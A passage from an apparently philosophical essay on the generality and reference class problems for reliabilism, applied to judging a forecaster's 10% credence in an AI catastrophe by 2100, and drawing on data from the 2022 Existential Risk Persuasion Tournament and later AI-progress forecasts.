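The drawback is that nobody can yet describe most types in full. Lyons imagines his uncle coming to believe, from watching Fox News, that immigrants are planning to destroy America. The type consists of whatever mental processes lead the uncle to hear, understand and accept the claim, together with parameters such as how well it fits his other beliefs, and is not simply "believing Fox News". The channel matters only indirectly, for instance if his affinity with it makes him readier to accept what he hears. Even with a complete psychology, a grader would still face two problems from the previous section that Lyons sets aside: in which environment to measure reliability and how far back a process begins.

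Under Lyons's rule, a different subject doesn't by itself mean a different process, any more than identifying a cat rather than a dog does. If Mara went through the same mental steps when she forecast treaties, those forecasts may be of the same type as her 10%, and her good record on them would count. But Lyons's examples of parameters include how many stored examples a mind has for a category, and how closely a new case matches them. Mara remembers dozens of treaties and no AI catastrophes, so if a similar law holds for forecasting, the parameter values differ and her record on treaties belongs to another type. Her 10% then belongs with forecasts made by splitting a question into steps, estimating each step without a close precedent in memory, and multiplying the estimates. Researchers could collect a record for something like that type by giving people unfamiliar questions that close within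 a year. Whether success on those questions would carry over to 2100 depends on the environment, which Lyons leaves for another theory.

### Where further detail makes no difference

In 2004, James Beebe proposed adding detail to a type until more detail no longer affects reliability. He starts with the broadest type whose processes all solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. He then looks for factors that change how often processes of that type produce a true belief. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) examines his rule closely.

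Suppose that people who use Smith's procedure identify trees correctly 80% of the time. When the tree is close, as Smith's was, they are right 90% of the time, so we narrow the type to close trees. In good light the figure rises to 98%, so we narrow the type again. The figure is still 98% on Wednesdays, so we ignore the day. A type is *homogeneous* when no further factor changes the figure, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one to which the process belongs. This rule is attractive because the figures, not the grader's preferences, determine which details matter.

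Dutant and Olsson point out that we can divide Smith's type by whether the belief produced was true. The figure is 100% for the true beliefs and 0% for the false ones, so a type that is right 98% of the time is not homogeneous. The same division changes the figure for any type that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, leaving only types that are always right or always wrong as homogeneous. If the rule selects any type at all, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable type and every false one from a perfectly unreliable type. A belief formed by wishful thinking would then be justified whenever it happened to be true.

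They also show that some obvious repairs don't solve the problem. Ignoring factors unless they make a big difference, say more than 20 percentage points, doesn't help, because restricting a type to its true beliefs or to its false ones can make a bigger difference than that. If a type is right 80% of the time, restricting it to its false beliefs lowers the figure by 80 points, and for any type at least one of these restrictions changes the figure by at least 50 points. Counting only factors that move a type across the threshold for being reliable fails too, because an unreliable type that includes some true beliefs rises above the threshold when restricted to those, and a reliable type falls below it when restricted to its false beliefs.

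A more promising repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on the probability of single events was the model for Beebe's rule. Salmon allowed only factors that we can identify without referring to the outcome. To estimate the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn, we may consider draws made with the left hand but not draws of red balls. This excludes the factor "produced a true belief". Dutant and Olsson object that it still allows factors that have nothing to do with justification. They imagine someone called Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is right much more often when there are maples nearby, so the rule would narrow his type to judgments made near maples, and might well count his belief as justified. We could even identify this factor without mentioning maples, by describing their DNA chemically. Dutant and Olsson argue that the rule fails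 because it measures how likely a belief was to be true in the circumstances, and even a bad method can be very likely to succeed in lucky circumstances.

Their other complaint is that there may be no single broadest homogeneous type. Suppose a forecaster goes wrong only when she is tired and the question is long-term. Her rested judgments are always right, so they form a homogeneous type, and so do her judgments about short-term questions. A rested judgment about a short-term question belongs to both types, and neither type contains the other. This is a smaller problem than the collapse into truth, because the grade is the same whichever type we choose. Adding detail to a homogeneous type never changes its reliability, so each type must be as reliable as the cases they share.

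In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa tries to prevent the collapse by letting us narrow a type only if the narrower type differs in the information-processing problem, the procedure, or the kind of system that carries it out. True and false beliefs can come from the same procedure for the same problem, so we may not put them in separate types. One objection is that good light is not a difference in the mind either, though it plainly affects reliability. Kampa replies that an information-processing problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that different surroundings supply different inputs. This keeps good light in the type, but someone surrounded by maples also receives different inputs from someone surrounded by oaks, so the bad judge of maples could again get a favourable type of his own. Dutant and Olsson had already noted that we can describe the problem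 in several ways. Smith, for example, is identifying the species of a tree she sees, identifying the species of that particular tree, and finding out whether there are maples nearby.

Since Mara's method produces credences, we would look for factors that change how often events happen when a forecaster gives them 10%. In the invented record, other people's multiplied estimates came to 10% for 100 events, and 25 of those happened. If nothing limits the factors, we end up with types in which either every event happens or none does, and nobody can say before 2100 which kind includes Mara's forecast. With Salmon's restriction, we could consider factors such as the subject, the number of steps and the forecaster's experience. But five yes-or-no factors would divide 100 forecasts into 32 groups of about three each, too few to tell a real difference from chance. Kampa's version might leave the type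 at "multiplied estimates", with its frequency of 25%, because a distant date need not change how people reason. But if a question about 2100 gives people different inputs from a question about next year, it may be a different problem, in which case the record doesn't apply.

### What the belief was based on

Juan Comesaña's rule, which Pettigrew borrowed to compare Dunn's theory with Tang's, defines the relevant type as believing this claim on the basis of this evidence, so there is no need to decide how much detail to add. In Smith's case, the type is believing that a maple is near on the basis of a certain visual experience. One can apply the rule without judging whether the evidence is good, because it requires only knowing what the evidence was and how often the belief is true when people base it on that evidence.

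Conee and Feldman press the generality problem against reliabilists, but as evidentialists they may face it too. A juror might hear conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe it only because of the defendant's haircut. The belief fits the juror's evidence but is still defective. To explain why, evidentialists have to add that a well-founded belief must be based on the evidence that supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Comesaña argues that every theory of well-founded belief needs this notion of basing, and that any attempt to explain it will run into the generality problem or something very similar. If evidentialists can take basing for granted, so can reliabilists, who can then use it to choose the type.

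*Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation* rejects both the claim that every adequate theory needs basing and the claim that basing is enough to solve the problem. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, also argues that the rule fails, that it commits reliabilists to damning new verdicts, and that evidentialists face no parallel trouble. Bad verdicts are easy to find. Suppose someone believes that gravity weakens with the square of the distance because a voice said so in a dream. The law always holds, so anyone who believes it on that basis is right, and the type is perfectly reliable. Lyons similarly objects that the rule ignores how the mind gets from the evidence to the belief. If Jones and Smith count only the look of the elm leaf as evidence, their beliefs belong to the same type. Comesaña could answer that Jones also relies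 on his belief about the number nine, but the type would still be perfectly reliable, because no other tree has that leaf.

We can avoid some of these verdicts by requiring reliability for several pairs of claim and evidence, starting with the exact pair and moving outward to similar ones. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly as a condition on knowledge. Someone who recognises one shade of red perfectly but gets every other colour wrong is reliable about that shade and unreliable about colours in general, so they may not know even that something of that shade is red. The dreamer also fails this requirement, because voices in dreams will support many false beliefs about physics. But this version needs a measure of similarity and a limit on how far outward we go, or we are again choosing between broader and narrower types.

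For Mara, Comesaña's exact pair gives the type "putting 10% on an AI catastrophe by 2100, given this evidence". This type has no actual record, and more people making the same forecast would not provide one. We can define its reliability over possible cases, as Tang and Pettigrew do, but we can't look up how often the catastrophe happens in those cases. Broader types take in forecasts of other disasters on similar evidence, then forecasts of large social changes, and eventually forecasts with known outcomes. As the type broadens, we get more data, but from forecasts that are less like Mara's.

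### Fewer situations instead of a narrower type

Buijsman thinks that some differences in reliability should not affect the type. He considers someone who cannot see a picture and simply believes an AI system that labels it "dog". The system might be right about more than 90% of its makers' test pictures but fail on most possible inputs, such as random static. Such a system can also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues of a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but was wrong about 97% of the possible poses. It labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

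The rules from Comesaña, Jönsson and Lyons put all of these cases in the same type. The user's evidence is always the system's output, an onlooker would describe the process in the same way, and the user goes through the same mental steps. That type is unreliable over all possible inputs. Buijsman finds it implausible that nobody can gain a justified belief from such a system, so he proposes measuring reliability over a smaller range. He would count only cases where the input is similar to the actual one and the resulting belief has similar content, or would have if it were correct. For a picture labelled "hammer", we would count other pictures that the system labels "hammer" and pictures of hammers that it misses.

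Buijsman illustrates the effect with facial analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that systems that classified faces by gender were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the worst-served group. On Buijsman's proposal, a user would be justified in believing the output for a white man's face and unjustified for many other faces. This may seem unfair, since the user did nothing differently, but it helps anyone who wants to know which outputs to trust, because an average over all faces would overrate some outputs and underrate others.

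Any method can look reliable if the range is small enough. Adding two numbers instead of multiplying them always gives the right product if the range contains only 2 × 2. Buijsman therefore wants the range to have a minimum size, and forbids choosing it by looking at where the method succeeds. He also requires that the method not succeed by accident. In an example he discusses, Fortuna has seen only one barn, which was yellow, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. In her district, many buildings of other colours are fake barns, but all the yellow ones happen to be real. She is always right there about yellow buildings, but only by luck. Buijsman leaves for later work a full account of what makes reliability accidental.

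In Mara's case, we would keep a broad type such as "multiplying the estimated probabilities of several steps" and look at questions similar to hers, which requires a way to measure similarity. Buijsman mentions a formula from research on AI systems that divides the difference on each variable by how much that variable usually varies, then adds up the results. Suppose how far ahead people forecast usually varies by 20 years. Mara's question is about an outcome 74 years away. A question about an AI product due next year differs from hers by 73 years, so its distance is 73/20, or 3.65. A question about a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2090 differs by 10 years, so its distance is 0.5 plus whatever we add for the change of subject. The pandemic question is closer to Mara's only if we add less than 3.15. The formula doesn't specify how much to add, and of the two questions, only the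 one about the product will have an answer soon.

The choice of rule therefore matters more for Mara's forecast than for Smith's belief, which passes under almost any rule. For Mara, the rules that lead to a type with plenty of results ignore the date and subject of her forecast, while those that consider them lead to types with few results or none. The table uses the invented records from earlier.

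| What determines the type | Type to which Mara's 10% belongs | Available record |
|---|---|---|
| The everyday word for it | Calculating, guessing or predicting | Very large, but a mixture of good and bad methods |
| The broadest category with the same verdict as the narrowest one suggested | All of Mara's forecasts, if the narrowest is her forecasts about technology | 250 scored forecasts |
| The most specific mental function | Going from exactly what she considered to 10% on this question | None |
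| Algorithm and parameters | Multiplying steps that she estimated without close precedents | None so far, though short-term tests are possible |
| The broadest homogeneous class, with no limit on the factors | Estimates of events that happen, or of events that do not | Unknown until 2100 |
| The same, but with only mental differences allowed | Multiplied estimates, or only those that supply similar inputs | Several hundred scored estimates, or perhaps none |
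| Claim and evidence | 10% on AI catastrophe by 2100, given her evidence | None |
| A broad type over a restricted range | Multiplied estimates, measured on questions like hers | None for the most distant dates; some for near ones |

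## Whether other theories of justification escape the problem

A grader who can't find the right type for Mara's forecast might blame reliabilism and judge her 10% by another theory of justification. Evidentialists such as Conee, Feldman and Matheson regard the generality problem as a reason to do so. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that evidentialists have the problem too, because any plausible theory must let people justify some beliefs by pointing out that they formed those beliefs reliably. Comesaña drew a similar conclusion from the need for a theory of basing, but Bishop's argument does not depend on that.

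### Knowing that a method works

Bishop's main example is Sandra, a doctor who has to judge whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a short procedure that she knows is more reliable than doctors' own judgment. Under this procedure, Sam is at high risk if his systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours, or if he is older than 62 and a half and has sinus tachycardia, a kind of fast heartbeat. Otherwise he is at low risk. Sandra applies the procedure and concludes that Sam is at low risk. Her belief is clearly justified, and Bishop thinks the natural explanation is that she knows the procedure is reliable and knows that she used it.

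Sandra knows a fact about a type, "using this procedure", but her reasoning also belongs to many other types, some of them unreliable. Bishop gives a second case, in which you know that someone is an expert on US history and believe them when they say Lincoln was the 16th president. You deferred to an expert, which is reliable, but if the expert was standing next to you, you also deferred to whoever was nearest, which is not. Suppose nobody can explain why the reliability of deferring to experts counts and that of deferring to whoever is nearest does not. Then nobody can explain why knowing about the expert's reliability justifies your belief, which is as much a difficulty for an evidentialist as for Goldman.

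The type that counts can't simply be the one the person deliberately chose to use, as Bishop's third character, Paula, shows. She spends the afternoon from noon to 4:55 balancing her checkbook, which takes a few thousand simple calculations, and the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying that they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she forms between noon and five. If she got 3,000 sums right and formed 20 optimistic beliefs, all false, more than 99% of the beliefs of that type would still be true. Paula chose her type as deliberately as Sandra did, and she can copy Sandra's reasoning that most beliefs of this type are true and her belief is of this type.

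### Whether evidence is enough

An evidentialist could deny that Sandra's knowledge of the procedure justifies her belief. Perhaps Sam's age, blood pressure and heartbeat justify it, and the procedure only helped her see what they supported. But your only evidence about Lincoln's place among the presidents may be what the expert told you. Sandra, too, may have looked for little other evidence about Sam because she was relying on the procedure. If such beliefs are unjustified, doctors could be justified in ignoring the methods they know to be most reliable, and Bishop doubts that anyone gasping on a stretcher would accept that. He also mentions models that predict violent reoffending better than parole boards do.

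Alternatively, it might be a basic principle that certain methods justify the beliefs they produce, for reasons other than reliability. Bishop replies that a defender of this principle would have to specify it so that it selects Sandra's method and excludes Paula's, and also explain what makes the selected methods good. Reliabilists could then use the same selection and add that those methods are good because they are reliable. To show that this selection would cover ordinary cases, he describes Andres, who naturally reasons by the same steps as Sandra but doesn't know that he does so or that the steps are reliable. Bishop argues that if the principle selects the procedure as the relevant type for Sandra, it must select it for Andres too. Unlike Andres, Sandra chose the procedure and knew its record, but these differences can't be what made it relevant, because Paula could say the same of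 hers.

In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replies that an evidentialist can account for the justification in all of Bishop's examples without facing any similar problem. In Paula's case, an evidentialist might point out that her evidence includes the success rate of her beliefs that afternoon, but also the fact that nearly all of them were sums and the last few were fantasies. Together, these facts give her no reason to expect the fantasies to come true, and we can say so without deciding which type her reasoning belongs to. Sandra has no comparable reason to discount the record of her procedure, so her evidence does support her conclusion.

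The same reply weakens Bishop's argument about Andres. An evidentialist can say that Sandra's knowledge of the procedure matters, and that Paula's knowledge of her afternoon would help if she didn't know so much else. On this view, Andres resembles Ivo, whose political hunches were reliable although he had never checked them. Reliabilists can't simply adopt this explanation, because it depends on what each person knows.

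Conee's reply is less helpful when the evidence is mixed. Suppose Sandra learns that her procedure is right for 95% of patients who exercise regularly but only 60% of those with diabetes. Sam exercises regularly and has diabetes, and nobody has studied patients like him. An evidentialist tells Sandra to consider all of this. That is good advice, but it doesn't tell her how confident to be. Conee and Feldman complained that "the relevant type" is empty until someone explains it, and a reliabilist could make the same complaint about "fits the evidence".

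Bishop seems right that people who rely on a record have to decide which record matters, whatever theory they hold, but he does not show that evidentialism is incomplete in the same way as reliabilism. Reliabilists need a type of process whose reliability determines whether a belief is justified, even if nobody knows how reliable it is. Evidentialists need only say what a person's evidence supports, and where the records conflict they can advise less confidence or suspending judgment. Bishop himself claims only that theories like evidentialism have no easier way to solve the problem than reliabilism does, not that he has refuted them.

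### Trusting Mara and checking her reasons

Someone who accepts Mara's 10% because of her track record reasons as Sandra does. They may reject reliabilism and treat the record purely as evidence, but they still have to decide what it is evidence of. In the invented records, events given 10% happened 14%, 30% or 25% of the time, depending on the type. An evidentialist who knows all three figures has more evidence than someone who knows only one, but still has no rule for combining them.

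A grader could instead ignore Mara's record and ask only whether 10% fits the evidence about AI. Bishop's argument does not apply to this grader, who makes no claim about the reliability of any method. But the grader must be able to explain why 10% fits better than 1%, which Mara would have reached if she had set her third probability at 0.025 instead of 0.25. Both numbers imply that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, so evidence that supports only this much doesn't favor either one.

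Evidentialists' usual examples don't require such precision. It is fairly obvious that we should suspend judgment about whether the number of ducks is odd, but few people could say that the evidence about AI supports 10% and not 7%. One natural way to defend a number is to look at how often similar events have happened. The grader then has to decide which events are similar, which replaces the problem of classifying Mara's reasoning with the problem of classifying the event she is forecasting.

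### Classifying the event

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A *reference class* is the set of cases in which we measure how often an outcome occurs, so that we can assign a probability to a single case. Any event belongs to many such classes, and its probability seems to change with the class we choose. An insurer who wants the probability that Alice will die this year can look at women of her age, people with her medical history or people in her job. Nobody else is exactly like Alice, so the insurer has to ignore some differences to get any data, and the answer depends on which ones.

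Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 have paid, including 9 of the 10 Boy Scouts and 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if we class him with everyone there, 90% with the Scouts and 67% with the Canadians. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither of those two groups contains the other, and the class of Canadian Scouts contains only Alfred.

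These figures show that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine other Scouts and the two other Canadians must all have paid, which makes eleven people when only ten did. Someone who used all the evidence would notice this, but someone who just picked a class would not, which is a point in favour of evidentialism. If eleven people had paid in total, though, the figures would be consistent with either answer, and we would again have to choose between the classes.

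Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative theory of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. Many people regard it as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome in some class.

On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot. The answer is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of length as equally possible, 1/4 if we use the area of a face instead, and 1/8 if we use volume.

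Logical theories define probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. They need a rule for which evidence to use, and the probabilities they give can also depend on the language in which we describe it. Suppose we draw one ball from an urn and it is red. A simple rule of the kind Rudolf Carnap studied adds one imaginary ball of each colour to those we have seen. The probability that the next ball is red is then 2/3 if we describe balls as red or not red, but 1/2 if we describe them as red, blue or green.

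Propensity theories define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but a set-up has many descriptions too. "Tossing this coin" may have a tendency of 1/2 to produce heads, while "tossing this coin from this height with exactly this spin" may have a tendency close to 1. We could avoid the problem by describing the whole state of the world at the time, but that set-up would never recur, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out its tendencies.

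Subjective theories treat probabilities as credences. Someone who requires only that a person's credences be consistent with each other avoids the reference class problem, but could not object if Mara put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 1% or 90%. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide what we believe and do. Requiring credences to match known frequencies gives more guidance, but then we have to choose which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had suggested treating the probability for an individual patient as a credence, and Devanesan replies that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations to use.

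Hájek's own remedy is to treat the probability of *A* given *B* as basic. Textbooks usually start instead with the probability of a single claim, and define the probability of *A* given *B* as the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*. In the rodeo example, the probability that an attender has paid is 90% given that he is a Scout and 67% given that he is a Canadian. These no longer conflict, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another, and there is no further fact about which of them is *the* probability that he has paid.

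This answers a question about what probabilities are, but someone deciding whether to ask Alfred for his ticket still needs to know how confident to be. Hájek concedes that this practical question remains. Mara's forecast raises the same question. A catastrophe might have a probability of 10% given one description of the world in 2026 and 1% given another, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know which description to act on.

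### Two problems in one forecast

The reference class problem concerns how to classify an event, and the generality problem concerns how to classify the process that produced a belief about it. Mara and someone who draws 10 out of a hat are forecasting the same event, so the same reference classes are available to both, but their processes are very different. Conversely, Mara may use one process to forecast both a treaty and an AI catastrophe, although these events belong to different reference classes.

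The generality problem and the reference class problem are more closely related for credences than for ordinary beliefs. We measure a process's calibration using, for example, the claims to which it gives 10%, and these claims form a reference class defined by how someone forecast them. Choosing a type for Mara's process therefore provides a reference class for the catastrophe, such as "events to which Mara gives 10%". The reverse doesn't hold, because we can class the catastrophe with accidents caused by new technologies without learning anything about how Mara reasoned.

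A forecaster's reliability can depend on both classifications. The following table divides the invented records of 10% forecasts by subject and by who made them.

| Forecasts of 10% | Political events | Technological events |
|---|---|---|
| By Mara | 4 of 40 happened (10%) | 3 of 10 happened (30%) |
| By others who multiplied steps | 9 of 60 happened (15%) | 16 of 40 happened (40%) |

Mara does better than the others on both subjects, and everyone does better on politics than on technology. A grader who knew only that Mara made a forecast, or only that it was about technology, would therefore lack relevant information. But the 30% is based on only ten of Mara's technology forecasts, so it could easily be due to chance.

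### Many predictions at once

Companies and hospitals make thousands of predictions about individuals. Roth and Tolbert show that these predictions are not arbitrary as a set, even if each one requires a separate choice of reference class. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within 12 weeks. Both models match the observed frequencies in every group checked so far, but they often disagree about individuals. Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to find a new group to check.

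Suppose the models differ by more than 5 percentage points for at least 5% of patients. We can divide those patients into two groups by which model gives them the higher probability. At least one group must contain 2.5% or more of all patients. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than 5 points, so the actual readmission rate must be more than 2.5 points away from at least one of them. With enough data to measure that rate, we can tell which model is wrong and correct it.

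For example, A might give 30% and B 10% to the same 1,000 patients out of 10,000. If 120 of them are readmitted, the rate is 12% and A is 18 points too high. Lowering A's prediction to 12% for this group improves its average Brier score there by 0.18², or 0.0324, and its score over all 10,000 patients by about 0.003. We then look for another large group on which the models disagree, and repeat. Each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and no Brier score can fall below zero, so the corrections must end. When they do, the models agree to within 5 points on at least 95% of patients.

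This is practical for a hospital with good records. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, it takes about 800 rounds and fewer than 34,000 cases if the models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and we want 95% confidence in the result. The number of cases does not depend on how much the hospital records about each patient. Nobody has to identify the right reference classes in advance, because the models' disagreements provide them.

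However, the procedure can correct a model only on groups large enough to have a measurable frequency. Suppose the two models agree about everyone except Alice, whose chance of readmission is 10% according to one and 60% according to the other. Her single outcome won't show which number was correct. Even if the models agreed about Alice, that would only rule out large errors that the procedure could detect by comparing them. Grouping patients another way might still reveal that both models were wrong about people like her.

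We could use the same procedure to improve two forecasting methods on thousands of short-term questions, and they might still give 10% and 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. That would be one disagreement among thousands, too small for the procedure to detect, and there would be no outcome to correct it. The guarantee also holds only if the data come from the same population as the cases we want to predict. Questions that closed by 2026 are not a random sample of a population that includes questions about 2100, so agreement on them doesn't guarantee agreement on questions about 2100.

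### A reliable shot that nobody can describe

Goldman has recently suggested that we can often do without a precise type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example is Geraldine, who plays basketball at her local gym. Her friend Henry sees her consistently sink more than 80% of her shots using roughly the same technique. Her success depends on her grip, her angle, where she looks and much else. Henry couldn't describe all this in detail, but he can conclude that she is using some type of process and that it is fairly reliable.

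Goldman concludes from the case that the generality problem arises well outside epistemology, since we judge the reliability of many processes that have nothing to do with belief. He also concludes that Conee and Feldman ask too much when they require a solution to specify a unique type for every belief, because an evaluator can be right to call a process reliable without being able to say much about its type.

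The example is convincing because Henry has seen so many shots. Suppose he wants to know whether Geraldine sinks 80% of her shots or only 50%. Seeing her sink one shot is weak evidence, because it is only 1.6 times as likely if she is the better player. Seeing her sink 42 out of 50 is about 245,000 times as likely if she is the better player, so he can conclude that she sinks 80% without any theory of her technique.

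He does, however, classify the shots roughly, because he is counting Geraldine's shots at this gym from where she usually stands. This classification causes no trouble while he is predicting her next shot of that kind. If she throws from the far end of the court, he has to ask whether whatever made her earlier shots succeed will still work at that distance. To answer, he would need to know something about her technique or see some long throws.

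Similarly, a grader can say that Mara is good at forecasting treaties and changes of government without knowing how she does it, because her record on 200 geopolitical questions is enough like Henry's 50 shots. Goldman's point helps here, since it means nobody has to solve the generality problem before trusting her on next year's elections. Her forecast for 2100 is more like the throw from the far end, and she has no track record at that range.

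People can sometimes recognise a reliable process before anyone has tried it. Beddor discusses the philosopher Keith Lehrer's case of a man called Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants in Truetemp's head a device that measures the temperature very accurately and gives him the corresponding beliefs. Beddor notes that nobody has ever actually formed beliefs this way, so it is unclear how to assess the process by its performance in the actual world. An engineer who had tested the thermometer and the other parts separately could still expect Truetemp's first belief about the temperature to be accurate. But the engineer would have to know what the parts were and how they worked together, whereas Henry did not need to know this about Geraldine. Someone grading Mara's 10% without repeated trials is in the engineer's position, and would need to know how she arrived at each of her three numbers and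 whether that way of estimating works on questions like hers.

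## What track records show about forecasts of AI and of the distant future

Mara's track record is invented, but researchers have collected real ones from people who forecast both ordinary events and the end of humanity. The largest collection comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger and colleagues reported that the tournament's four months of debate changed few minds.

### The tournament of 2022

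The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) organised the tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Superforecasters* are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that closed within about a year. The experts typically studied threats to humanity at universities, research labs or think tanks.

All 169 participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then joined online groups with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. The two sides debated each other in the later stages of the four-stage tournament. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that closed in 2024 and 2030. The most distant questions, which ran to 2100, would close too late for such prizes, so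 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Mara forecast a broader outcome, which requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe of that kind was 2.13%, about a fifth of her 10%. The two groups were closer, in relative terms, about catastrophes from all causes together, with medians of 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters.

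We could trust the number from the people who know most about AI or the one from the people who have forecast other things most accurately, but neither group is quite what its name suggests. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. The 3% may therefore belong to a narrower type than "forecasts by AI experts", such as forecasts by AI experts with an unusual interest in extinction. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions about the next year, while these forecasts run to the end of the century.

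### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had closed, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two sides' accuracy, which was nearly equal overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd in a class of 100, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

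The ranking was different for the questions about AI. AI systems did better on four tests than most participants had expected, but the experts had given these results higher probabilities than the other participants had.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
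| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

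This is a real case of the generality problem. The superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall, less accurate on AI, and more accurate on these two green technologies. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on the green technologies, where it was slow. The record on AI seems the natural one to use for a question about AI in 2100, but if the relevant type is "specialists' forecasts of progress in their own field", the record for that type is mixed, and the AI results alone make it look too good.

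The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they were not independent. Language models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. Suppose we treat each side as a single forecaster who gave the probabilities in the table. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If instead anyone who foresaw one result would have foreseen the others, the four count as one piece of evidence, and the ratio is only between two and four.

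Besides, all four concern what AI systems can do, not what harm they cause. More capable systems make it more likely that societies will depend on AI, so the results are somewhat relevant to the first number in Mara's calculation, 0.8. They are much less relevant to her third number, 0.25, which concerns the death toll.

Individual participants on both sides failed to beat two rules that require no judgment, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A rule can have an excellent record on such questions and still be useless for Mara's. For example, the no-change rule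 always gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0%, so its record on that subject would be perfect until a catastrophe happened.

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill may still affect the accuracy of long-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of the risk from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If people who disagree about 2100 make similar forecasts for 2025, we can't tell which of them is right from what happens in 2025. Whether or not skill matters, a grader can't yet use these scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

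More of the questions close in 2030. One of them, also about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a similar comparison, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This fits the tournament's results, though the two studies are not fully independent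 because both included the MATH benchmark.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the year ended. Some experts told Alexander that they see no anomaly here. They are right about any single miss, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A long series of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance, but these misses may share a cause, as the four benchmark results did.

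Someone who knows that a forecaster's probabilities for AI milestones are usually too low can raise them, much as Foster and Hart would relabel the forecasts of a badly calibrated weather forecaster. It is less clear whether to raise the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. Faster progress might bring dangerous systems sooner, but it might also improve the defences against them. The same correction applies to catastrophe forecasts only if they are of the same type as milestone forecasts in the relevant respect, and nobody has scored a forecast of an AI catastrophe against an actual one.

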